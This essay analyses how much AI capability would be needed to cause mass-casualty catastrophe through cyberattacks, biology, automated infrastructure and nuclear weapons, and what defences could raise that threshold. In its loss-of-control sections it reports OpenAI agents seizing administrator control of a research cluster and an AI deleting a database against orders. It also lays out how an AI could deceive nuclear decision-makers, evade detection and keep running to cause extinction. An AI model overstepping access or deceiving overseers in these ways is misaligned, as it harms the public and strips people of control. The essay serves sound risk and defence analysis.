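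Many organizations can't fix vulnerable software promptly. A hospital may have to test a repair before installing it on equipment that patients depend on. The energy industry still uses old systems that weren't designed to be on the internet, and some equipment is too old to support modern security controls. The NCSC advises taking such systems offline if nobody can repair or monitor them. That would remove the exposure, but the organization may have connected the equipment so that fewer staff could run it. NCSC's *Cyber chief* blames years of "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organizations exposed.

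Haigh acknowledges that none of his advice is new. The defences already exist, which is encouraging. But organizations have had the same advice for years without following it, so there is little reason to expect them all to follow it in the few months before open models catch up.

The problem is worse for organizations with no security staff. In one year, the NCSC's Early Warning service told 8,500 organizations that attackers might already be inside their systems. A bank can hand such a warning to a team that works through the night, but at a small charity it may sit unread until the office manager returns from holiday. The charity also has nobody to install fixes within hours or watch its network at weekends.

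Small organizations could rent more of their software from large providers, which install fixes for all their customers at once. This is probably the most realistic way to protect them, and AISI notes that most organizations already rely on cloud services. But a flaw in a provider's systems could then affect every customer, the kind of common failure that Buterin's defences have to avoid.

Hardening can therefore raise the capability needed to attack a well-run bank much more easily than the capability needed to attack the easiest target in the country. The easiest target matters most to a thief who wants money from anyone, but a catastrophe requires much more than one easy target.

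### From a breach to a catastrophe

In November 2026 a cyberattack disrupted Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits and pensions. The prime minister said that AI tools appeared to have enabled it, though the government has not said which tools, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement* reported that some services were still offline a week later. But regular benefit and pension payments continued, and the department promised not to penalize people who missed appointments because of the attack.

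This was serious harm by the standards of ordinary government, but far short of ten million deaths. The NCSC had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. It said that these attacks used no new weaknesses and that AI gave attackers no abilities that ordinary attackers lacked. The attacks had, however, become faster, cheaper and more persistent. Britain survived all 80 of the nationally significant incidents that the agency counted in the year to August 2026.

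An attacker who has broken into a network must usually do several more things to cause a catastrophe through software alone:

- Reach a system that people's lives depend on. Most companies don't have one.
- Make it fail in a way that kills people, despite safety devices and staff who can take over by hand.
- Do this in a great many places at about the same time, before the other operators can react.
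- Keep the systems from working, or damage them beyond quick repair, while engineers try to restore them.

Suppose an AI disabled a thousand hospitals at once and 50 patients died in each before the staff recovered. The 50,000 deaths would make it one of the worst attacks in history, but Sotala's figure of 10 million is 200 times larger. To reach it, the AI would have to hit far more places, do much more damage in each, or keep them out of action for much longer. Backup generators, paper records and rehearsed recovery plans all make this harder, and defenders can use them without finding every bug.

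AI may already be able to take some of these steps in easy conditions. AISI's second test network, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack involving operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. The newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. Like The Last Ones, Cooling Tower had no active defenders. Harming people through a real plant would also involve further obstacles that depend on the machinery.

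Attacking many organizations at once would be much easier if their systems shared a weakness. Banks, governments and national infrastructure rely on many of the same encryption methods. If an AI found a practical way to break one of these methods, it could attack thousands of organizations without looking for a separate flaw in each, and replacing the method everywhere could take years. The US National Security Agency warned in December 2026 that discoveries by leading AI companies, together with possible advances in quantum computing, were a "significant threat" to the systems that protect key information.

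A breach can also be one step in a route to catastrophe that doesn't otherwise depend on software, for example by giving an escaped AI computers to run on. In July OpenAI's agents gained administrator control of a research cluster while only trying to pass a test. An AI that used such access to run hidden copies of itself might damage nothing at first, and the computers' owners could easily mistake its activity for an ordinary intrusion.

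## Biology: how much skill an attacker needs and what defences could do

A disease spreads without further effort from the attacker because each infected person can infect others, whereas killing ten million people by disabling hospitals requires the attacker to keep reaching more hospitals. If everyone who catches the disease infects two more people, ten cases lead to more than ten million after twenty rounds of infection.

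The danger threshold for biology therefore depends largely on how much skill it takes to make something that spreads. Bostrom's team of five could ruin the world with a disease but not with one small bomb, because the disease would keep spreading after they released it.

How far a disease spreads also depends on the world, which is why Nielsen used pandemics to show that recipes for ruin don't depend on physics alone. Epidemiologists measure spread by the reproduction number, $R$, the average number of people whom each infected person infects. If $R$ is below 1, the outbreak shrinks, and a release that infects $N$ people leads on average to

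$$\frac{N}{1-R}$$

infections in total. At an $R$ of 0.8, a release that infects 1,000 people leads to about 5,000 infections. At an $R$ of 1.2, in the simplest models, the same release would eventually infect nearly a third of a population with no immunity. A defence that moves $R$ from 1.2 to 0.8 would force an attacker to infect millions of people directly, which is far harder.

### What beginners managed with AI help

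Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps beginners in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people from the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model how scientists make a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff gave them goals and safety training but no instructions.

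Three of the five tasks formed the core of the sequence. Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent), a difference well within what chance would produce. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded compared with 55.3 per cent of the group without it.

Nine successes are too few for a firm conclusion. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it, but the work proved much harder than they or the experts they consulted expected. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

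Hong and colleagues therefore pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. AI may have made no difference or hindered people slightly, but it probably didn't multiply their chance of success by more than about 2.6. This analysis deserves less weight than one planned beforehand because the researchers chose it after the trial, but other results also suggest some benefit. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, so people with AI tended to get further before they failed.

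If AI multiplied a 5 per cent success rate by 1.4, two more people would succeed for every hundred who spent eight weeks trying. Even those two might not be able to make a weapon, because Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and didn't ask anyone to combine the tasks into a complete project.

### Whether the result applies to 2026 models

The trial is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Hong and colleagues say it may not be an appropriate estimate of the worst case. The participants struggled partly because the models often gave them wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong supplies, and newer systems may make fewer of these mistakes. No comparable trial of 2026 models seems to have been published.

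Computer-based tests suggest much larger effects. In Zhang (2026), *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, beginners with AI were about 4.2 times as accurate as beginners with only the internet, and beat experts on three of the four question sets that had expert scores. SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risk, had early access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The model exceeded every human expert's score on SecureBio's knowledge tests. Its results on longer practical tasks were strong but less conclusive.

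Such scores are a poor guide to laboratory success. The 2025 models also did very well on biology tests, but the people who used them still mostly failed in the laboratory. Participants in both groups of the Boston trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because it's easier to learn what healthy cells look like from a video than from text.

Users may also have limited the results. Zhang found that models working alone often did better than beginners using the same models. In the Boston trial, 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine. A more capable AI that directed the work, and asked for photographs when it needed them, might get much better results from the same people. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that a superintelligence might need only a couple of human assistants with access to a laboratory. In the trial, willingness and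 a good laboratory weren't enough for beginners who had to work out what to ask a 2025 model, but the trial didn't test how they would do with a superintelligence in charge.

### Known weapons and new ones

AI companies have to judge what their models can do without waiting for such trials. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower threshold, CB-1, if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the higher, CB-2, if it could give a well-resourced team the rare expertise needed to develop a new weapon.

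In the safety test summaries it published between July and October, Anthropic (2026) treats its models as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It calls the CB-1 judgement cautious, and says it is difficult to be fully confident that any model really provides this much help. So the judgement doesn't contradict the Boston trial. A company that can't rule out a danger has good reason to add safeguards, even if the average beginner would still fail.

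Anthropic also treats Claude Haiku 5.5, a small, fast model it released in October 2026, as having reached CB-1. If that is right, help with known weapons no longer requires the most advanced AI.

The case for CB-2 is less settled. Anthropic's June 2026 report, *Claude Fable 5*, called its finding that the threshold had not been crossed "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It added that Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards at all. By September, experts who tested Mythos 5.1 still found its new ideas weak and its strategic judgement poor. Opus 5.5, released later that month, sometimes misrepresented research because it relied on abstracts, and it made scientific errors that users without the relevant expertise didn't notice. Beginners in Boston similarly couldn't tell which answers were wrong.

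MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* points out that these findings depend heavily on the opinions of the experts Anthropic consults. Expert testing is slow and hard to repeat, but it is probably still better than relying on automated tests, because those predicted success in the lab poorly.

Anthropic's thresholds describe the help a model can give, not what would result from it, so they are not danger thresholds in the sense used here. If a model reached CB-1 in a world that was well prepared for every known weapon, its help would be much less likely to cause a catastrophe. A new disease is harder to prepare for, because it won't be on any supplier's list of dangerous sequences and nobody will have a vaccine for it. The gap between CB-1 and CB-2 therefore matters most for defences that rely on recognizing the threat.

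### Screening orders for DNA

One defence is to screen orders for DNA, which laboratories often buy from companies that make it to order. A careful supplier compares each order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, it investigates the customer and the intended use before deciding whether to fill the order. If every supplier refused an attacker, the attacker would have to get the material some other way, which would usually take more skill.

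For years suppliers screened orders voluntarily. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, who works in the industry, asks the US government to regulate it. His company loses time and sometimes sales by screening, while a competitor that doesn't screen can take the order. He also warns that comparing orders with known threats will become less reliable as AI helps people design sequences unlike anything in nature.

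The United States first tied nucleic acid synthesis screening to federal funding in 2024. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* describes a framework that required researchers with federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic nucleic acids from suppliers that followed it. In May 2025 the president ordered officials to revise or replace the framework. They published the new policy on 5 November 2026, fifteen months after his deadline, and it takes full effect in October 2027.

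The new policy is considerably stronger than the old one, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative. Suppliers used to vouch for their own screening, but now NIST will test their screening systems, including by trying to fool them. Suppliers must verify their customers and keep records for at least eight years, and screening systems must report flagged orders to federal authorities. The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA inside the buyer's own laboratory. These machines must refuse any job that an approved screening system hasn't authorized. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

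The policy's largest gap is that it binds only people and organizations that take federal research money, so a private company or individual without such funding can still buy from a supplier that screens nothing. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report on coverage in the journal *Science*, quotes biosecurity experts who welcomed the policy but noted that it applies only in the United States and doesn't cover the many benchtop machines already in use. NIST also has a lot to do in a short time and may not get the money it needs.

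Congress could close the largest gap. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* describes a January 2026 bill that would make gene synthesis companies screen their orders and customers, regardless of who is paying. There are related bills in the House of Representatives and in California. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), which researchers, national security experts and former White House officials signed in June, also calls for mandatory screening. As of mid-November, NTI hoped Congress would pass a combined bill early in its next term.

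Screening rules in one large country may affect suppliers in others. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to sell to American customers, even without a treaty. A supplier with no American customers would not have this incentive. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are working on their own measures.

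### How much screening could achieve

Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics, wants more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90 per cent to recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80 per cent of suppliers screened and nine in ten of those caught a dangerous order, screening would stop an attacker who picked a supplier at random 72 per cent of the time, but it would never stop one who knew which suppliers didn't screen. Sentinel Bio therefore also wants to keep attackers from finding out which suppliers are lax.

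Average screening coverage gives little protection against an attacker who can choose the supplier with the weakest checks. It helps more if the attacker can't tell which suppliers those are, particularly if a failed attempt brings in the police, as a flagged order may under the new American policy.

In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) explain how Sentinel Bio's strategy has changed. Technical advances mean that screening gene-length orders is no longer enough by itself, and AI agents may make many current screening methods inadequate unless suppliers improve them. They are optimistic about the improvements under development, but accept that screening may one day become less robust than they had hoped. They are therefore starting to work on other parts of the supply chain, such as contract research companies and automated laboratories.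 As far as they can tell, nobody works full-time on securing benchtop synthesizers.

Screening probably raises the skill needed for an attack with a known agent by a useful amount, especially for beginners. It would do much less against the kind of attacker CB-2 describes. People who have championed screening openly acknowledge its limits. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, one of the experts quoted by 王, calls it necessary but only one tool among many. She wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help against natural pandemics.

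### Buterin's arithmetic

Defences that work after a pathogen is released don't depend on recognizing the attacker. Buterin proposes several that would slow the spread of any airborne disease. Buildings would have better ventilation, filters and short-wave ultraviolet lamps that kill microbes. Passive tests would tell people within hours that they were infected, so they could stay at home. Medicines would strengthen the body's general defences in the nose and lungs. In July 2025 he described such methods as under development.

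He suggests that cleaner air might cut transmission by a factor of 4, early warning of infection by 3 and stronger immunity by 1.5. These multiply to 18, and he puts the overall reduction at perhaps 10 to 20 times. He says this would stop every existing airborne disease from spreading, even measles.

Estimates of measles' reproduction number in a population with no immunity usually range from 12 to 18. An 18-fold cut would bring it to between 0.67 and 1, so Buterin's claim just about holds. But a 10-fold cut, the low end of his range, would leave it between 1.2 and 1.8, and measles would still spread. This is a small correction, because most diseases spread much less easily than measles. Even a 10-fold cut would be far more than enough to stop a disease with a reproduction number of 3.

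A more serious problem is coverage. If the measures divide transmission by $k$ but reach only a fraction $f$ of it, the reproduction number falls from $R_0$ to

$$R = R_0\left(1 - f + \frac{f}{k}\right).$$

If an 18-fold cut applies to only half of all transmission, total transmission falls about 1.9-fold. Better filters would hardly help, because even perfect protection for that half would only cut the total by a factor of 2.

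| Reproduction number with no defences | 10-fold cut everywhere | 18-fold cut everywhere | 18-fold cut to half of transmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.17 | 1.6 |
| 12 | 1.2 | 0.67 | 6.3 |
| 18 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 9.5 |

An 18-fold cut would have to reach about 71 per cent of transmission to stop a disease with a reproduction number of 3, and about 97 per cent to stop one with a reproduction number of 12. A rich country might reach 71 per cent by fitting out its schools, offices, shops and trains. Reaching 97 per cent would require good air in nearly every home, which is hard to imagine without the transformed economy that Buterin assumes.

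Multiplying the three factors also assumes that each measure removes the same share of whatever transmission the others leave. But the measures may well overlap. Filters in an office and a test that keeps a sick worker at home prevent some of the same infections, and neither does much to protect the worker's family. If a fifth of transmission happened in homes that none of the measures reached, an 18-fold cut everywhere else would cut total transmission only about 4-fold.

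Buterin offers his figures as rough guesses and says they fall far short of what is theoretically possible. The figures support his claim that cleaner air, testing and immunity could together make a large difference, but they don't show that a country could rule out a pandemic by installing filters in its public buildings.

### Detection, vaccines and time

Even partial protection gives people more time to respond. Suppose a disease infects ten people in a city of 10 million, with a reproduction number of 3 and cases that double every 4 days. After about 40 days, it will have infected one person in a thousand. A city that notices the outbreak then has about 27 more days before one person in ten has been infected.

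If Buterin's measures reach half of transmission and each round of infection takes as long as before, cases double about every 9.6 days and the city has 64 days. If the measures reach 60 per cent, it has about 111 days. Going from 50 to 60 per cent coverage adds more time than going from zero to 50, because growth slows sharply as the reproduction number approaches 1. These figures are illustrative and ignore the slowing of the epidemic as people become immune.

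Detecting an outbreak sooner also helps. The common PCR test finds only viruses whose genetic sequence is already known, so it could miss a new one. Sequencing can read the genetic material in a sample of air or sewage without anyone having to know in advance what to look for. Buterin thinks that if enough places did this continuously, a disease that spread quietly, like the ones in *AI 2027*, could hardly reach the whole world undetected. In the imagined city, a system that detected the outbreak once one person in 10,000 had been infected would add about 13 days.

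Detection only helps if people act on the alarm. Someone has to decide that an unfamiliar sequence is dangerous, perhaps before anyone is ill, and persuade people across a city to change their behaviour. Frequent false alarms would make this harder. Detection is therefore most useful when it triggers measures that people have already agreed on, such as turning up the ventilation in every public building.

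Vaccines take longer. Britain authorized the first thoroughly tested Covid-19 vaccine in December 2020, less than eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, which was very fast by historical standards. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, wants to cut the time needed to develop a vaccine for a new disease to 100 days. In the imagined city, a vaccine ready in 100 days would still come too late with no other defences or with 50 per cent coverage, and only just in time with 60 per cent. People would also need to make enough doses and give them to everyone. A city can, however, have masks, filters and stored supplies ready before it knows what the disease is.

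Buterin hopes for better defences than the Covid vaccines, including treatments that people could make locally and that would work against many diseases. Such treatments would greatly raise the level of AI capability needed to cause a catastrophe, because an attacker would have to overcome them as well as infect people. But they do not exist yet, and an attacker with a good AI might be ready first.

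### Whether attackers have the advantage

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that attackers may currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. The report says this tentatively, based on one study, so it's reasonable to think that AI probably increases attackers' advantage, but by an unknown amount. It also warns that AI built for defence can help attackers, as tools for finding software flaws do.

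Attackers have the advantage before a release, because they can choose among suppliers and countries while defenders have to watch all of them. After a release, the advantage shifts towards defenders, because air filters slow the spread of any airborne disease. Cleaner air in schools would also reduce colds and flu, and a government could justify part of the cost of filters on those grounds alone, which isn't true of most defences against catastrophe.

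Timing favours attackers, though, because a country that decided to clean the air in its public buildings would need years to do it. A disease released halfway through that work would spread as it does in the half-protected city in the example above, where the measures slow the epidemic but don't stop it.

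## Automated infrastructure and existing weapons

Cleaner air and DNA screening would raise the danger threshold, but people can lower it by connecting AI to equipment that can do harm. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, examine this problem in *The Loss of Control Playbook*. They use "loss of control" to mean, roughly, that people can no longer reliably direct or stop an AI and serious harm follows.

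An obvious way to prevent this would be to list the capabilities that make an AI dangerous and test for them. But Stix and colleagues found that researchers don't agree on which capabilities matter, which smaller skills make them up, or how much of each would be too much. The American research institute RAND found the same lack of consensus in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*. Stix and colleagues therefore concentrate on three things outside the model, which companies and governments can already control:

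- The deployment context is the job the AI does and the place where it does it. An AI that scans old documents for an army is in a much less dangerous position than one that helps the same army choose targets.
- Affordances are the things the AI can reach, such as the internet, an email account or a tool for running code.
- Permissions are what it may do with them. An AI might be able to open a social media site and read it, but not be allowed to post.

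They mainly advise giving an AI only the affordances and permissions its task requires, as Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend. They would rule out a few deployments entirely, including direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits.

### An adviser and a controller

Suppose an electricity company uses an AI model to help run part of its grid, and the harm in question is a day-long blackout in a city of a million people. At first the model has no network connection and only suggests what to do based on readings that engineers type in.

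To black out the city, the model would have to work out which lines to disconnect, get someone to disconnect them, and overcome the equipment and staff that normally keep the power on. Suppose these steps require capability scores of 50, 80 and 60. The second is the hardest because a trained engineer would have to follow strange instructions without asking why. The model must complete all three steps, so it needs a score of 80.

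The company then lets the model operate the switches itself, because it reacts faster than people. The second step now takes almost no skill, and the score needed for the whole route falls to 60. A model that scores 65 can now cause the blackout, which it could not do as an adviser, even though the model itself has not changed.

| What the company allows | Work out what to disconnect | Get it disconnected | Overcome the protections | Score needed |
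|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser with no access | 50 | 80 | 60 | 80 |
| Controller with free use of the switches | 50 | 10 | 60 | 60 |
| Controller whose commands an operator must approve | 50 | 70 | 60 | 70 |
| Controller with a separate safety device | 50 | 10 | 90 | 90 |

These scores are invented, but the last two rows illustrate choices a real company would have. Requiring an operator's approval helps, but perhaps less than the company hopes, because someone who approves two hundred sensible commands a day may stop reading them. The safety device in the last row blocks any command that would cut off more than a few thousand homes at once, and the AI can't reprogram it. With this device, the company gets most of the benefit of automation and a higher threshold than it had before. The device would also block such commands from a hacker or a tired engineer.

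More access also makes accidents worse. Stix and colleagues describe a fault in GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early OpenAI models. When users asked what a certain rare string of letters referred to, the model explained the word "distribute" instead. An engineer puzzled by an error like this in a model's advice would probably ignore it, but a model controlling the power grid could disconnect the wrong substation before anyone noticed.

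A blackout in one city is still far from a catastrophe. To cause a catastrophe, the AI would have to cut off power to many cities for weeks, and operators elsewhere could take manual control once they heard about the first blackout. But they would have less time to react if forty companies used the same model and it failed everywhere at once.

### The state of vulnerability

Stix and colleagues think society will probably reach a "state of vulnerability", in which an advanced AI has enough capability, resources, affordances and permissions to cause a loss of control, or could get them by itself. The AI has then in effect reached the danger threshold for that kind of harm, even if nothing has happened yet. They compare this state to a bomb that someone has assembled but not lit. The trigger could be misalignment or what they call a pure malfunction, such as the fault in GPT-2 and GPT-3.

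An AI could gain this much access in two ways. People might give it too much, perhaps because they misjudge the risk or because their competitors are doing the same, and no single decision would have to look reckless. The AI might also get the access itself by exploiting a security flaw or persuading people to grant it. OpenAI's agents did something like this on a small scale in July 2026, when they gained administrator control of a research cluster that nobody had meant them to control.

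In September 2026, society did not seem to have reached this state. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cited the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which judged that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. According to Axios, AI would have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. People could give AI access to those systems without any advance in AI.

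Stix and colleagues expect that limits on what AI systems can access will work for now but weaken later. The more capable an AI is, the more money a company loses by keeping it away from important work, and a country that restricts its military AI may fear falling behind a rival. This is a serious problem for Narayanan and Kapoor, whose case depends on operators keeping such limits. They can reply that companies also lose money when an automated system goes wrong, and that customers and regulators punish them for it. Those losses and penalties give companies good reason to prevent frequent, visible failures, but much less reason to guard against a rare disaster that would mostly harm other people.

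Stix and colleagues also argue that a society in this state would almost certainly lose control eventually, because nobody can guarantee that an AI will never malfunction. If the chance of a disaster is $p_t$ in year $t$, the chance of at least one in $n$ years is

$$1-\prod_{t=1}^{n}(1-p_t).$$

At a constant 1 per cent a year, the risk of disaster comes to about 63 per cent over a century. But if the yearly risk starts at 1 per cent and people halve it every year, the total never reaches 2 per cent. So disaster is nearly certain only if the yearly risk doesn't shrink fast enough. Stix and colleagues partly allow for this, since they think monitoring, testing and emergency plans might hold off disaster indefinitely.

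They may also overstate the danger of pure malfunctions. Most faults would make an AI useless, and a faulty AI is unlikely to complete a long series of harmful steps by accident, though a misaligned AI could do so on purpose. Accidents become much more dangerous when the effects of a single error spread on their own.

### One fault in many places

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a defective update to Falcon, a program that protects computers from attack. The update made Windows machines crash and restart repeatedly, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* (2024). Doan and Day (2024) reported in *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1%* that it affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1 per cent of those running Windows.

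That small share was enough to ground flights, take broadcasters off the air and cut customers off from health care and banking, according to Arab News. Silicon Republic reported that one in four of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies, suffered disruption, at an estimated cost of $5.4 billion. To cause this much disruption, an attacker would have needed to reach only the computers that airlines, banks and hospitals relied on.

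Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike says most Falcon sensors now up and running* notes that such outages are more dangerous because a few large suppliers provide so much critical technology. Suppose a thousand companies each use a different security program, and each program has a 1 per cent chance of failing on a given day. On an average day, about ten companies will have a failure, and the others can help them. If all thousand use one program with the same chance of failing, they will all have a failure together on about one day in a hundred. The average is still ten failures a day, so a government that looked only at the average would not see the difference.

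The companies had installed Falcon to make themselves safer. Defensive software often needs deep access to the machines it protects, so a faulty update, or an attacker who controls its updates, can do more damage than they could through an ordinary program. Relying on one widely used security product can therefore create a new way for a catastrophe to happen, even as it prevents others.

Recovery was quick. By 25 July, six days after the outage, over 97 per cent of Falcon's Windows installations were online again, according to CRN's *CrowdStrike CEO Kurtz*. Delta, the airline with the worst disruption, cancelled thousands of flights but said its operations returned to normal that morning. If the 97 per cent is a share of the machines that crashed, about 250,000 were still down.

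The conditions for recovering from the CrowdStrike outage were unusually good, though. The company knew what it had sent out and wanted to fix it, the computers were undamaged, and nobody was trying to stop the repairs. An AI that intended harm might change its attack as engineers responded, or make machinery destroy itself. The outage is strong evidence that a fault can spread quickly through shared systems, but weak evidence that people could recover as quickly from an attack.

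### Three degrees of loss of control

The outage is also a useful test of how Stix and colleagues classify harm. They use severity, meaning how many people suffer and how badly, and persistence, meaning how hard it is to stop the harm. This gives them three degrees:

- A deviation does limited damage and is easy to contain. One of their examples is an AI that deleted a database after its user had told it to change nothing.
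- Bounded loss of control does great damage, but people can contain it, perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control is permanent and affects all of humanity, as extinction would.

They draw the line between the first two at about $1.4 billion in losses, a figure adapted from a US government standard for a national-level event. They searched 130 works for scenarios, found 40 that involved loss of control, and judged 12 concrete enough to estimate the cost. Eight were bounded and four were strict.

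The CrowdStrike outage cost nearly four times the $1.4 billion threshold for a deviation, so an AI that caused it would be well above that threshold. But most of the machines were working again within a week. Stix and colleagues' graph cannot show an event that is costly but brief, because they used the same estimate of economic cost for both severity and persistence. They acknowledge that the two may differ and suggest further research on such cases.

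This matters for hardening, because spare equipment and rehearsed repairs mainly make harm less persistent. The bounded category is also very wide, ranging from $1.4 billion to just short of an existential catastrophe, so an AI capable of bounded loss of control might still be far from able to kill ten million people.

### Weapons that already exist

Nuclear weapons that can kill millions already exist, so the hard step for an AI is getting command of them or influencing whoever commands them, as in Sotala's example of a nuclear power's leader. The difficulty depends on how governments run their arsenals.

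RAND looked at nuclear weapons in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a May 2025 study. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, describes the method in an article for Scientific American, *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would want to.

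RAND considered three ways in which AI might lead to nuclear war, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). A government might deliberately give AI a part in nuclear decisions. An AI might deceive the people who make those decisions, with false messages about an enemy or with manipulated technical data. Or an AI might gain control without permission, if safeguards were weak. In their chapter *Military Artificial Intelligence as Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, Maas, Matteucci and Cooke identify six ways in which AI used in, around or against nuclear weapons and their command systems could make escalation more likely.

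A rule that only a human may order a launch deals with the first of RAND's three ways, and makes the third harder if the weapons physically can't fire without that person. It does little about deception. A president who has a few minutes to respond to a warning must rely on sensors and other people's analysis. If an AI produces much of that analysis, one mistake or convincing lie may be enough to cause a launch, even if the AI has no control over the weapons. Several independent sources of warning would make this less likely. Forces that can survive an attack would also help, because the president would have time to wait.

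RAND found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, the explosions wouldn't reach everyone, because people live in too many places. Vermeer says the fires would probably put less ash into the air than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and that there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland. He expects some people would survive and could eventually rebuild the population.

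That conclusion is about the threshold for extinction and offers little reassurance about the threshold for killing ten million people. If an AI launched all 12,000 warheads, each would need to kill only about 830 people on average to reach ten million. A small part of the arsenal, aimed at large cities, would be enough.

### Disease, climate and what an AI would need

Vermeer's team considered disease more dangerous. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could be enough for the species to recover. But the team thought someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone it infected. The AI would then have to find and kill the communities that had isolated themselves. The team couldn't determine whether extinction by this route was likely, and couldn't rule it out.

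The climate scenario came closest to disproving the hypothesis. Ordinary global warming would not cause extinction even if AI accelerated it, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer says a few hundred megatonnes of them, less than the weight of plastic people make each year, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. According to The Sociable, RAND called this a true extinction threat but found it unclear how AI would be instrumental in causing it. An AI would have to run chemical production on a huge scale and hide it from governments.

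Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction:

- the objective of causing it
- control of the physical systems involved, such as chemical plants or the means to launch missiles
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection
- the ability to keep running without people to maintain it.

Automation could supply the second and fourth of these without making the AI any more intelligent. If chemical plants were automated, an AI that gained control of them would have to deceive fewer workers. If robots repaired data centres, the AI would have less need to keep technicians alive.

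The Existential Risk Observatory objects in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that an AI could kill everyone after first taking control, which would require far fewer deaths. It gives the example of the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people, or about one in 8,000 of the Netherlands' 9 million inhabitants. The country then surrendered.

The Observatory is right that conquerors seldom need to kill everyone, and that RAND's study therefore leaves out an important route to extinction. But Rotterdam is a poor guide to how hard that route would be. The Dutch surrendered to a country whose army was already fighting on their territory, and the number of deaths doesn't reflect the work of building that army. An AI would need another way to make surrender seem unavoidable, such as controlling weapons, power stations and food supplies. How much of this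 control it would have to take by force depends partly on how much people had already handed over.

The Observatory also asks why an advanced AI would limit itself to the three methods RAND studied, which is again the problem of unlisted routes. RAND's work is good evidence that some well-known methods are harder than they sound, but it can't show that an AI much smarter than RAND's researchers would find no others.

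Despite the result, Vermeer recommends having fewer nuclear weapons, limiting the most powerful greenhouse gases and improving pandemic surveillance. All three would help whether the threat came from an AI, a government or, in the case of disease, nature. He opposes shutting down AI development because people would lose its benefits.

### Whether an AI would destroy what it runs on

There is a good argument that reliance on fragile infrastructure also protects society. An AI runs on chips that need electricity and cooling, so an AI that brought down the power grid might be one of the first systems to stop working. For now, people also maintain all of this infrastructure. RAND researchers quoted in The Sociable expected that if a pandemic killed enough of those people, the infrastructure AI relies on "would almost certainly shut down".

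This argument works for an AI that has to survive to get what it wants. Such an AI can use only the routes that leave it running. If $S$ is the set of those routes, the capability it needs is

$$T_S(w)=\min_{r\in S}c_r(w)\ \geq\ T(w).$$

Suppose an AI needs a capability score of 70 to collapse the world's power grids, 80 to release a disease that kills most power station workers, and 95 to take control gradually while keeping the power stations running. An AI that doesn't care about surviving needs only 70. An AI that depends on the grid and its workers needs 95, because only the third route preserves both. This dependence raises the required score by 25 points, even though both AIs are in the same world.

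That gap shrinks as machines replace the workers. If robots can run power stations and replace broken chips, the AI can survive the disease, and the score it needs falls from 95 to 80. If its data centres also have their own power supply, it can survive the collapse of the grids and needs a score of only 70.

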